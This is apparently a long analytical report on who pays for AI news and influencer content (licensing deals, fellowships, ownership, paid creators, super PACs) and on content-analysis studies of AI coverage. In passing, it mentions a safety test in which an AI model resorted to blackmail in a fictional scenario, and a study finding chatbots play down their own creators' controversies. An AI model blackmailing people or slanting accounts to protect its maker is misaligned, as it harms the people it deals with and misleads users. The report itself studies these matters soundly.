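OpenAI gives money to journalism as well. In January 2025 it agreed to fund four new Axios local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, according to Nieman Lab (2025). Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, had recently complained about companies "begging OpenAI and Google for money". In July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. An OpenAI executive said in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026)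 that the company values such partnerships because "they demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". He meant this as proof that the motive wasn't commercial, but a company promoting its product would also want to show that it benefits society.

### The Tarbell fellowships

Critics of the AI industry pay for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months and pays them to cover AI. Its fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News. Its backers include the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that manages the fortune of a Facebook co-founder and has ties to Anthropic.

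In late 2025, NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC, objecting to who had paid the reporter and not to the reporting. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

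OpenAI was right about the disclosure. Readers should know when an organisation in a story has helped pay the person writing it, and NBC didn't tell them until OpenAI complained. But the complaint gave no reason to doubt that the threats happened.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the center keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs coverage. People at three of the host companies agreed that their own editors were in charge. That answers the charge that donors dictate stories, but a newsroom with a free reporter covering AI will still probably run more stories about AI, whatever their slant, and fewer about subjects for which nobody offers a free reporter.

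Tani thinks that fellows have produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should "think twice" about reporters paid by a group with a point of view. He discloses that his own employer, Semafor, briefly took a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He also asked for the opinion of a leading thinker on media ethics, who declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

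### Owners

An owner can hire and fire the editor, so ownership can influence a newsroom more than a temporary licence or a fellow who stays a few months. Jeff Bezos owns The Washington Post and founded Amazon, which sells AI services and has invested in Anthropic. He has admitted that he is "not an ideal owner" with regard to the appearance of conflict. A spokeswoman once told Columbia Journalism Review that the Post "discloses its ownership within articles when applicable". More recently, WBUR's *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure* found that several editorials didn't mention Bezos's interest in the matters they discussed.

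AI companies have also begun to buy media outlets. Landymore reports that OpenAI bought the technology talk show TBPN in the spring of 2026, though the article misspells the show's name and gives no price or terms. TBPN has a large audience in Silicon Valley. OpenAI now owns a programme that would naturally cover OpenAI and its competitors, which is a more direct conflict of interest than any licensing deal. The purchase alone doesn't show that the programme's content has changed.

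The same article lists other technology bosses with media holdings, including Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, who bought Time. The magazine has also had four Tarbell fellows, so its AI coverage has had ties to both the industry and its critics.

### Whether the money changes the coverage

No published study seems to have compared how outlets cover AI before and after they sign a licensing deal, accept a grant or change owners. A good study would count critical and favourable stories in those outlets and, over the same months, in similar outlets that made no deal. The second group would help separate the effect of the money from a general change of mood about AI. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the outlets that signed may have been friendlier to AI to begin with.

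OpenAI's deals with news companies evidently don't keep their newsrooms silent on big stories. Axios has taken OpenAI's money, but it published the report on employees' fears about the strongest models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal, whose owner has one of the largest known deals with OpenAI, ran the interview in which Coxon described his colleagues' fears. The Associated Press licenses its articles to OpenAI, yet it annoyed OpenAI staff by insisting in its Stylebook that AI doesn't think. But published articles can't show what a newsroom softened or never assigned.

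The older evidence about the Post's coverage of Amazon is thin. In 2017 the media watchdog FAIR, a frequent critic of corporate news, reviewed a year of Amazon coverage in the Post, the Times and the Journal. Only 6% of 190 stories leaned negative, and none was an investigation. FAIR has cited this figure against the Post, but it combines three newspapers, and Bezos owns only the Post. If all three covered Amazon equally gently, his ownership can't be the reason.

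A Post employee admitted to Columbia Journalism Review that they did "less critical thinking about Amazon" than about Facebook, Google or Walmart, out of gratitude for a job that wouldn't exist without Bezos. In the story it was examining, the Review found no evidence that the paper had deliberately favoured Amazon. A firewall between donors and editors wouldn't stop the kind of influence the employee described, because nobody gives an order, though one person's remark can't establish how common it is.

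*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured an effect of this kind in chatbots and found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies in particular. The researchers gathered bad news about AI companies from New York Times articles and from links on the technology forum Hacker News. They left out stories that involved several companies, and kept seven companies with enough coverage, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The study doesn't cover newsrooms, but under deals like the Post's, a reader may see a newspaper's reporting on OpenAI only as a summary written by ChatGPT.

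## Online creators paid to promote or warn against AI

By 2026, companies selling AI, political groups defending the industry and nonprofits warning of human extinction were all hiring people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. These creators usually deal directly with the sponsor or its agency and decide how much to tell their viewers about the money. At a newspaper that has a deal with OpenAI, by contrast, an editor still decides what the reporters write.

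### Advertising AI products

The largest known fees are for ordinary advertising. Google and Microsoft have paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each, according to *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026), a summary of a CNBC report. A deal typically covers several months of posts or videos in which the creator shows how an AI tool helps with real work. Some creators refuse such offers, including one who said he couldn't back a technology that would leave ordinary people struggling to earn a living.

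CNBC got these sums from a person who knew the private terms and declined to be named, as Plunkett (2026) notes in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*. Plunkett is openly hostile, calling the products "garbage", but includes a more typical price. Megan Lieu, a business influencer whose biggest sponsorship has been with Anthropic, says her largest contracts are normally around $30,000, a twentieth of the figure in the headlines.

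Smaller companies recruit less famous people. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined a TikTok campaign for an AI study app called Jenni. The company behind the app offered young creators, including at least one apparent high-school student, cash bonuses for videos that went viral. None of the videos Indicator reviewed disclosed the payment on screen or in the audio. The company also runs accounts that show students arguing with their professors. Actors and employees play the parts, and the videos Indicator reviewed didn't mention that either.

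### "I'm Team USA"

Build American AI, the sister organisation of the super PAC Leading the Future, pays creators to promote a policy. The nonprofit exists to run advertisements for the industry's legislative aims, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A month after that report, it began a $10 million campaign for a national AI law that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

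The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of Build American AI's creator campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) quotes at length from Lorenz's article in WIRED. Agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Build American AI supplied sample lines, including "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US" and "I'm Team USA!!!" Creators who used the first line would be presenting a sponsor's message as something they had just found out for themselves.

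The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, creators praised American AI in posts about family routines or getting organised. One, who makes videos about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would create jobs. She and another creator marked their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI. The second phase was about China. A briefing document shows that the group wanted to add political commentators, business leaders and men's lifestyle channels to the left-leaning mothers it had started with.

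The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against big technology companies, and its press release is less accurate than the article it quotes. The release calls the posts "undisclosed", although the two creators had labelled theirs as ads. It also says the super PAC Leading the Future is "behind" the fake news site Acutus, but the evidence shows only that one of the PAC's contractors used the site.

### How tracked links exposed a campaign

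On 16 November 2026, Philip Dowdell reported that over 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money to share a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. His investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, appeared on the site whose parent group campaigns on AI companies' conduct. He attributes the posts to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers and pays them for results. A firm that pays for each click has to know whose post the click came from, so it gives every creator a different link. Those links exposed the campaign in five steps:

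1. An influencer posts an article on X with a shortened bit.ly link, which doesn't show where it leads.
2. A reader clicks on it. Before the article opens, the browser passes almost instantly through another address, mycreator.studio. That address carries a code for the creator and the campaign.
3. Dowdell searched X for other posts whose links took the same detour and found more than 8,000. Most had nothing to do with AI. When he sorted them by the page they led to, at least two dozen campaigns concerned AI.
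4. He then connected the detour to Urban Legend. In 2022 WIRED had identified a different web address that the firm used, and links from that address had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021. Many of the links also end in a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor, and none names another source without naming Urban Legend too.
5. The evidence of payment comes from an old copy of the firm's own software, from December 2023. It contains the agreement with creators, who "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also posted "Wanna be a paid influencer?" with a referral link to the firm.

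The first four steps are strong evidence that one firm organised the posts, and Dowdell published his data for others to check. The fifth is weaker because it relies on general terms that were almost three years old. An influencer whose post nobody clicked may have earned nothing from it, so Dowdell was right to write "likely". Urban Legend declined to comment.

The links don't identify the client, though one post carried an ad notice naming Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Several campaigns helped the chip maker Nvidia, for instance by praising the sale of its H200 chips to China, but that doesn't prove Nvidia paid for them.

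Other sites dropped the "likely" within days. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) includes "allegedly" in its summary but not in its headline. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) also states the payment as fact in its headline. According to its summary, all 80 influencers praised exports to China, but Dowdell's 80 are spread over two dozen campaigns on different subjects. The summary also gives their reach as 14 million followers, which can't be a count of people who saw the posts, since many followers miss any given post and some follow several of the accounts.

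### Articles that were themselves promotion

Somebody probably paid for several of the articles as well as the posts about them. The site Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus", so a reader who followed an unlabelled post could arrive at a page that the publisher itself classed as advertising.

The evidence is less direct for two other sites. Lyceum, which launched in June 2026, published some unsigned policy editorials in its first two months, and Urban Legend's influencers promoted all of them. Upward News sells what it calls "native editorial advertisements", which look like its ordinary articles. It ran an unsigned article praising the Nvidia sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours of its publication. Urban Legend could hardly have found the article, won a client and set up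 a campaign that quickly, so it probably knew the article was coming. None of the three sites answered Dowdell's questions.

"Pro-industry" only loosely describes what the influencers shared. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are too "woke", and that the Trump administration is right about chips and China. OpenAI's president helps fund the network that includes Build American AI, so Urban Legend seems to have worked both for his allies and for people attacking his company. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI, and Urban Legend runs conflicting campaigns on other subjects too, so someone worried about AI may also have been a customer.

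### Paying creators to warn people

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A video it paid another channel to make with it got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. ControlAI was paying for audiences that other people had spent years building, so these numbers don't show that its message was popular. Some of its joint videos have titles that resemble Upworthy headlines, such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

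ControlAI helped write the script for at least one video, in which the animation channel Rational Animations presents very advanced AI as a significant extinction risk. According to *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, which introduces the video, one of the channel's writers wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, and the group then gave "extensive feedback" over several rounds. Sample lines like Build American AI's leave a creator more freedom than this kind of collaboration. But the video's makers explained the arrangement publicly, whereas readers learned about the sample lines from a journalist.

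The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also helps fund the Tarbell fellowships, runs a grant programme for creators. The programme has funded at least 30 projects, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. In *Digital Media Accelerator*, the institute describes the programme's aim as "raising awareness and understanding" of AI, but also tells applicants that AI companies are "recklessly racing unchecked", which suggests that it favours work that warns against AI. A separate $250,000 grant, described in the institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), supports work to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media".

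The institute also advertises directly. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the institute could spend up to $8 million on a campaign called Protect What's Human, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The advertisements praise "the hands who built this country" and don't mention extinction, at least in the passages Hardin quotes. Leaving it out may make the campaign more persuasive, because research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its possible worries about AI, below losing jobs.

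The Frame Fellowship trains creators. Drew Spartz was speaking at its closing event in Berkeley when he described retitling his blackmail video "murder". *The Frame Fellowship* advertises an eight-week programme in San Francisco that covers flights, housing, meals and production costs and pays a stipend. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the first group, in early 2026, had 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. A second round added 14 more, according to *Meet the fellows*. A fellow's fundraising page on Manifund names ControlAI as one of the programme's partners.

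Fellows had to devote 60% of what they published during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society. The quota didn't require a particular conclusion, so a video about automation at work would count. But the organisers choose the fellows and mentors, and they didn't aim for a range of opinions. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an early plan for such a programme, promised donors "attention arbitrage", at about 120 minutes of viewing for each dollar. That engagement metric, familiar in advertising, measures how long people watched, not whether they understood or believed what they heard.

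### The two sides compared

| Payer | Sum | Control over the script | Disclosure | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft | $400,000 to $600,000 per creator, over months | Creators demonstrate the product; the terms are private | Required by law | Unknown |
| Build American AI | $5,000 offered per TikTok video | Sample lines and a briefing document | Two known posts had an ad label but didn't name the payer | One creator had 412,000 followers |
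| Urban Legend's unknown clients | Probably a fee per click or sign-up | The campaign sets the article to share | Missing from most posts | Over 80 accounts with 14 million followers in total |
| ControlAI | Unknown | Its head co-wrote one script | Publicly acknowledged partnerships | 1.6 and 1.8 million views for two videos |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month planned for creators | Creators apply with projects; further control unknown | Public programme | Unknown |
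| Frame Fellowship | Travel, housing and a stipend | 60% of posts about AI's effects | Public programme | 25 fellows in two rounds |

The industry has far more money. One creator at the top of the Google and Microsoft range would cost as much as six months of the Future of Life Institute's programme. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by the end of August 2026. It was about to spend some of that defending data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. At $100,000 a month, $50 million would fund the institute's programme for over 40 years. Nobody has published how much Build American AI spends on creators, so the difference in creator spending could be smaller.

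In the known cases, the groups that warn about AI are also more open about their programmes. They advertise the fellowships, publish grants and boast to reporters about sponsored videos. This helps journalists more than viewers, because somebody who comes across a Frame fellow's TikTok won't have read the Frame website, and a public programme doesn't guarantee that each video carries a notice. Reporters have also investigated the industry's campaigns more closely, partly because activists like Dowdell do much of the research, so a hidden campaign by groups that warn about AI would be less likely to be discovered.

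### Election ads that don't mention AI

Both sides also spend money on elections, in much larger amounts. Leading the Future has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Its main opponent, Public First Action, wants stricter AI rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, which makes an AI company the biggest known funder of the side that calls for regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI companies, their executives and investors at over $180 million before the 2026 midterms.

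Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often don't mention AI. Leading the Future gave $20 million to a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters and another $20 million to one aimed at Republicans. The first praised a candidate in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", and the second praised a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First Action's super PACs similarly backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with ads suited to each party's voters. Nothing in the super PACs' names (Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values) suggests AI either, so viewers can't learn what the donors want from the small print.

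Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores in New York. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance watchers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That is a plausible explanation, but donors who want allies in Congress also have a simpler reason to support candidates who are sure to win.

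Some of Public First Action's money is as hard to trace as its opponent's. Sledge writes that Anthropic gave the group millions on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action has passed about $24.3 million to its super PACs. If it kept to the condition, that money came from other sources, which a nonprofit doesn't have to disclose.

Build American AI has also bought the appearance of popular support. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000, roughly a dollar a name, on advertisements asking people for their contact details, then described more than 500,000 people as "grassroots" supporters. The people seem to be real, but typing an email address under a call to "beat China" is weak evidence of support for the group's plans for AI law. Transformer also reports that Public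 First Action describes itself as fighting "Big Tech", though it has taken money from Anthropic, which was then worth $380 billion.

### What US law requires

American law treats a paid video about a chatbot differently from a paid video about a politician. The Federal Trade Commission requires creators to disclose payment for commercial content on social media but exempts political messages. A New York Times investigation, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, describes the rules. No federal regulation requires influencers to disclose that a campaign paid for their support, and the Federal Election Commission has never acted on the several proposals it has received for one. Four states require disclosure, but only for state and local races.

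The commercial rule covers advertising like the videos for Jenni. A video about beating China in AI is harder to classify, because it sells no product and supports no candidate. The federal rules, as the Times describes them, don't seem to require Build American AI or ControlAI to make creators name the group paying them. A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in June 2026 would require disclosure from anyone paid by a candidate or a political committee, but it might not cover creators paid by a nonprofit for videos about an issue. Takano admits that campaigns could also hide payments by routing them through layers of contractors.

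One of TikTok's own rules discourages creators from disclosing payment. The platform bans paid political advertising, including posts by paid creators, so a creator who doesn't mention the money is less likely to lose the video. An influencer whom a candidate for governor of California had paid $22,000 said they agreed to put the disclosure in the comments because TikTok removes posts it recognises as paid politics. The notices ended up in a hidden section for comments that might be offensive. Some agencies prefer not to disclose payment anyway. One told a woman in Michigan that "the paid partnership label will not be included in any posts", which she said put her off.

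### "I'm not going to take money from anyplace if I don't agree"

Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers, has been paid by at least seven politicians or groups supporting them. He defends his work by saying that he would have supported them all anyway. He at first criticised one candidate, the billionaire Tom Steyer, who paid him $21,500, but says he came to see Steyer as the strongest choice. Greene may be telling the truth, but his followers couldn't judge that without knowing about the payment. He wants clearer disclosure laws himself.

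ControlAI paid Hank Green, who makes *SciShow*, but evidently didn't buy his opinion. After taking the money, he told reporters that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which is close to the opposite of his sponsor's message. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel, without a sponsor.

A sponsor can change what viewers see without changing any creator's mind. Suppose 100 creators each make one video a month about AI, and half are hopeful and half are worried. If a sponsor pays 20 of the hopeful ones to make five videos each, viewers get 130 hopeful videos and 50 worried ones that month, instead of 50 of each. A fellowship that pays worried creators to make more videos has the opposite effect. YouTube's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* counts a video made for an advertiser as an endorsement when the message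 reflects the creator's own "opinions, beliefs or experiences", so creators who mean what they say still need to label the video.

The defence doesn't apply to some paid videos. The Times found a woman who complained in videos about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and urged people to vote for a Senate candidate there. She lives in Kansas City, Missouri, and had promoted Steyer in California a few weeks before.

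## What counts of AI coverage show, and what the cases share

Fake reporters and imaginary drone attacks become famous because they are unusual, so they can't show what most AI coverage is like. To find that out, researchers use content analysis, in which they collect hundreds or thousands of articles and sort them by fixed rules, for instance by whether an article stresses benefits or harms.

### The year before ChatGPT

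*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines AI coverage in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded 208 articles with AI as a central topic. The sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't show how these newspapers have covered chatbots since then.

By their definition, a technology is in a hype phase only if articles describe it in grand, enthusiastic language and the amount of coverage is growing. Unlike the usual complaint that hype goes beyond the evidence, this definition doesn't depend on whether the claims are accurate, so even a true sentence calling AI "revolutionary" counts as hype language.

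Most of the 208 articles contained neither hype nor what the researchers call disappointment rhetoric, statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Disappointment was more common than hype. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two and was connected with industry people working on the product. Coverage had dropped since its 2019 peak but was still far above its level in the early 2010s. The researchers concluded that AI wasn't in a hype phase in these papers.

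Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. That lead comes mostly from the Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and stressed benefits in 58% of them. The Post stressed benefits in 29% of its articles and the Times in 38%. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits and costs would be almost tied, at about 42% and 40%.

The choice of sources made a bigger difference:

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
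|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a stake include university researchers describing their own systems, who were also noticeably positive about them. The table doesn't prove that adding a critic changes an article's tone, because a reporter writing up a product launch may see no need for a critic, and a company under investigation may refuse to comment. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% at the Times still stressed costs, compared with 7% at the Journal.

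Corvinus University of Budapest's press release, *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), misstates, or at least blurs, one of these findings. It names the Times as the most critical of the three papers, but in the study that was the Post, which stressed costs in half of its articles. The press office may have been thinking of how often the Times challenged sources with a vested interest.

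### Why the counts disagree

Other researchers have reached quite different conclusions. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies, most of which had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI, according to Nielsen. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. Magalhães and Smit found fascination with ChatGPT but also much tension and uncertainty, and they reject the idea that journalists have systematically hyped AI.

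The findings disagree partly because the studies cover different periods. Most of the studies Nielsen cites predate the boom in generative AI. Vicsek and colleagues note that coverage surged in 2023. They add that some studies of the period after ChatGPT's release found more attention to risks, while another found that positive coverage still dominated.

A count's result also depends on which outlets it includes, as the gap between the Journal and the Post shows. A researcher who read only business newspapers could easily conclude that the press covers AI very favorably.

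There has been so much AI coverage since ChatGPT that most researchers have analysed only headlines or parts of articles, which can change their results. The BBC's story about the blackmail test, for example, would count as alarming in a study of headlines but as milder in a study of full texts.

Researchers also define hype differently. Vicsek and colleagues count only enthusiasm, so they would find no hype in an article repeating that AI could "kill all humans." Others include dystopian fears and would consider the same article a prime example.

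These studies all measure the tone or subject matter of articles, not their accuracy. A newspaper could give balanced coverage of AI's benefits and drawbacks and still be wrong about both.

### Quoting the industry

A common complaint is that the press serves the AI industry. If it did, coverage would mostly quote people from AI companies, rarely quote critics, and take a favourable tone.

The evidence on quotations supports the complaint. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. She also found that the newspaper described industry figures as "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat works for The Maybe,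 a firm that wants such coverage to include more voices from outside the industry, but anyone with the articles could repeat her count. In the earlier sample from three newspapers, about three quarters of the 208 articles cited someone from a company, and only eight cited an activist.

The word reporters used for the technology may have affected whom they quoted. In *AI hype in journalism*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, Dodds reports that articles about automation quoted mainly government officials and administrators, but that technology executives took their place once "AI" became the usual term. Staff at the Associated Press also relabelled existing automation projects as "AI" to win funding and prestige. Uncritical coverage probably isn't peculiar to AI. In the same special issue, only about 11% of coverage of the metaverse, the virtual world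 that technology companies promoted a few years ago, was found to be critical.

The evidence on tone is weaker. Nielsen cites Canadian researchers who found that technology news was generally optimistic and included very few critical voices. But in 2021 and 2022 the Post and the Times stressed drawbacks more often than benefits, even though they often quoted company people, so quoting executives doesn't mean a newspaper agrees with them.

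Magalhães argues that journalists who treat AI's arrival as inevitable serve the big technology companies, even when they write critically, because readers never hear that society could refuse. He would like more space for people who call for "radical resistance". His point about missing voices is fair, but the claim that such coverage serves the companies is hard to test. A trade union warning its members about layoffs also assumes that AI is coming, and few people would accuse it of serving the industry.

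### Panic compared with other news

Another complaint, often from people who work in technology, is that the press spreads panic. If they are right, AI news should be darker than other news, and catastrophe should be one of its main subjects.

Piper and Pearman tested the first part in *The Many Morals of AI* (2026). They collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models identify each article's "moral", the lesson a reader would take from it, and rate the article as positive, neutral or negative. North American articles were much more likely to teach caution, with words such as "risk", "greed" and "bias", and less likely to mention progress or cooperation.

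About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. But Piper and Pearman also rated 4,000 articles that had turned up in their search and were mainly about something else. In North America, 41% of those were negative. American and Canadian papers were therefore gloomier about AI than papers elsewhere, but less gloomy about AI than about other subjects. (The comparison articles all contained the term "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" somewhere, so they may not be typical of everything these papers publish.)

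Piper and Pearman also report that the regional gap in cautionary morals shrinks from 15 percentage points to five once they adjust for how negative each article was. But articles that warn readers about AI are usually negative as well, so adjusting for negativity removes much of the gap almost automatically. The comparison with non-AI articles is better evidence.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms mentioned in 12,385 articles from six countries. Among American articles that reported any harm, 37% covered social, economic or environmental damage, 31% covered deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20% covered failures and dangers of the systems themselves, a category that includes loss of control. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African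 articles but 25% of the Israeli ones, and misuse was most prominent in Australia and the UK.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an earlier version by the same team, covered 27 countries and sorted the harms into six groups. Existential risk came fifth, ahead of only environmental risk. Pictures of robots may also be less common than people think. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues studied 818 images from AI articles in six German print outlets and found that most showed people.

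American outlets also worried about different things depending on their politics. Right-wing outlets mentioned misuse in 43% of their articles about AI's harms, and left-wing outlets in 36%, but they often feared misuse by opposite political sides. Right-wing outlets warned that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets warned that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. When they wrote about unsafe systems, right-wing outlets tended to discuss machines powerful enough to end humanity, while left-wing outlets described how easily ChatGPT's safeguards broke. Readers of the right-wing coverage might therefore complain of panic, while readers of the left-wing coverage might think AI barely worked.

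So the charge of panic doesn't fit ordinary coverage up to 2024, though it could still fit particular weeks. The large counts stop in the autumn of 2024, two years before the extinction warnings led the evening news. They also give every article the same weight, regardless of how many people read it. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so their results mostly describe news that is free to read.

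### Missing what came next

The third complaint is that the press underrates AI. If so, we would expect coverage to dwell on what AI can't do, dismiss forecasts of much stronger systems, and look too cautious a few years later.

The articles from 2021 and 2022 fit this fairly well. 53% mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and 57% mentioned something it did well. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people at most mental work) hardly appeared, usually when someone was calling them unrealistic. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses. ChatGPT came out within months.

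One Times writer correctly described the AI of 2021 as "clunky and erratic at times", but Vicsek and colleagues suggest that articles about present limits can leave readers with the impression that little will change. Still, 41% of the articles did compare the present with the future, and most of those predicted that AI would improve.

To settle this complaint, a researcher would have to check each claim about what AI could or couldn't do against the systems of the time, and each forecast against what happened. Counting positive and negative articles can't do that, and nobody seems to have made those checks on a large scale. There are individual examples. In 2025 a columnist wrote that GPT-5 had "regurgitated" other people's mathematics, about a year before OpenAI's models were producing new proofs by the hundred. But such examples don't show how common these misjudgements were, and for every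 underestimate a critic could find an overestimate, like the claim about the ten Erdős problems.

### What the coverage does to people

Experiments on audiences have produced smaller effects than alarmed critics or advertisers might expect. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans each watched one of ten randomly assigned video segments about AI in self-driving cars or finance. The segments differed in how much they exaggerated, whether the outcome was good or bad, and whether they came from a neutral source, an international broadcaster or a scientific institution. The viewers then rated how credible they found the scientists, the journalists and the source.

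Hype had little direct effect on the credibility of scientists. Ratings of journalists and news sources depended more on people's existing attitudes to AI, their emotions and who had made the video. People who felt more anxious rated everybody lower, but the researchers couldn't assign anxiety at random, so people who distrust the news may already be more anxious about AI. The study had only about 62 people per segment, so it could have missed small effects. A single video also can't show what years of exaggeration do to trust.

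Framing changes how people react to an article. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people read news articles about robots that work alongside factory staff. They judged the positively framed articles much more favourably than the negative ones, and the difference was largest in their emotional response. Framing also affected how they weighed the risks against the benefits, which suggests they did more than notice an article's tone.

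Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a claim common in September 2026, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. People who had read apocalyptic warnings remained just as concerned about present problems. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes takes this to mean that debating long-term risks doesn't have to make people less alert to current ones.

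That is good evidence against the distraction argument's claim about readers. The argument also makes a claim about newsrooms, but an experiment on readers can't show whether editors dropped other stories to make room for ones about extinction.

Researchers generally know more about what people think of AI than about how news changes it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only about 12% were survey experiments. A survey can show that people hold a mistaken belief without showing where it came from. In one study of visitors to an American state fair, 88% wrongly believed that surgical robots already operated on their own. The belief may have come from the news, films or the word "robot".

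### Ten cases side by side

The table compares ten of the best-known cases from 2023 to 2026. "Core claim" means the main thing a reader would have taken from the headlines.

| Case | Where it began | Who gained | What headlines left out | Correction | Did the core claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attack, 2023 | A colonel's talk | Briefly, the speaker, his hosts and news sites | That nobody had died, even in the story | The colonel took it back within about two days | No |
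| Blackmail test, 2025 | Anthropic's safety report | Anthropic, news sites, video makers | A fictional scenario with only two options | None, though some articles explained the test below the headline | Yes, but only in the test |
| "Your Brain on ChatGPT", 2025 | A preprint | The researchers, news sites | 54 people, and 18 in the last session | The team listed words to avoid | Partly |
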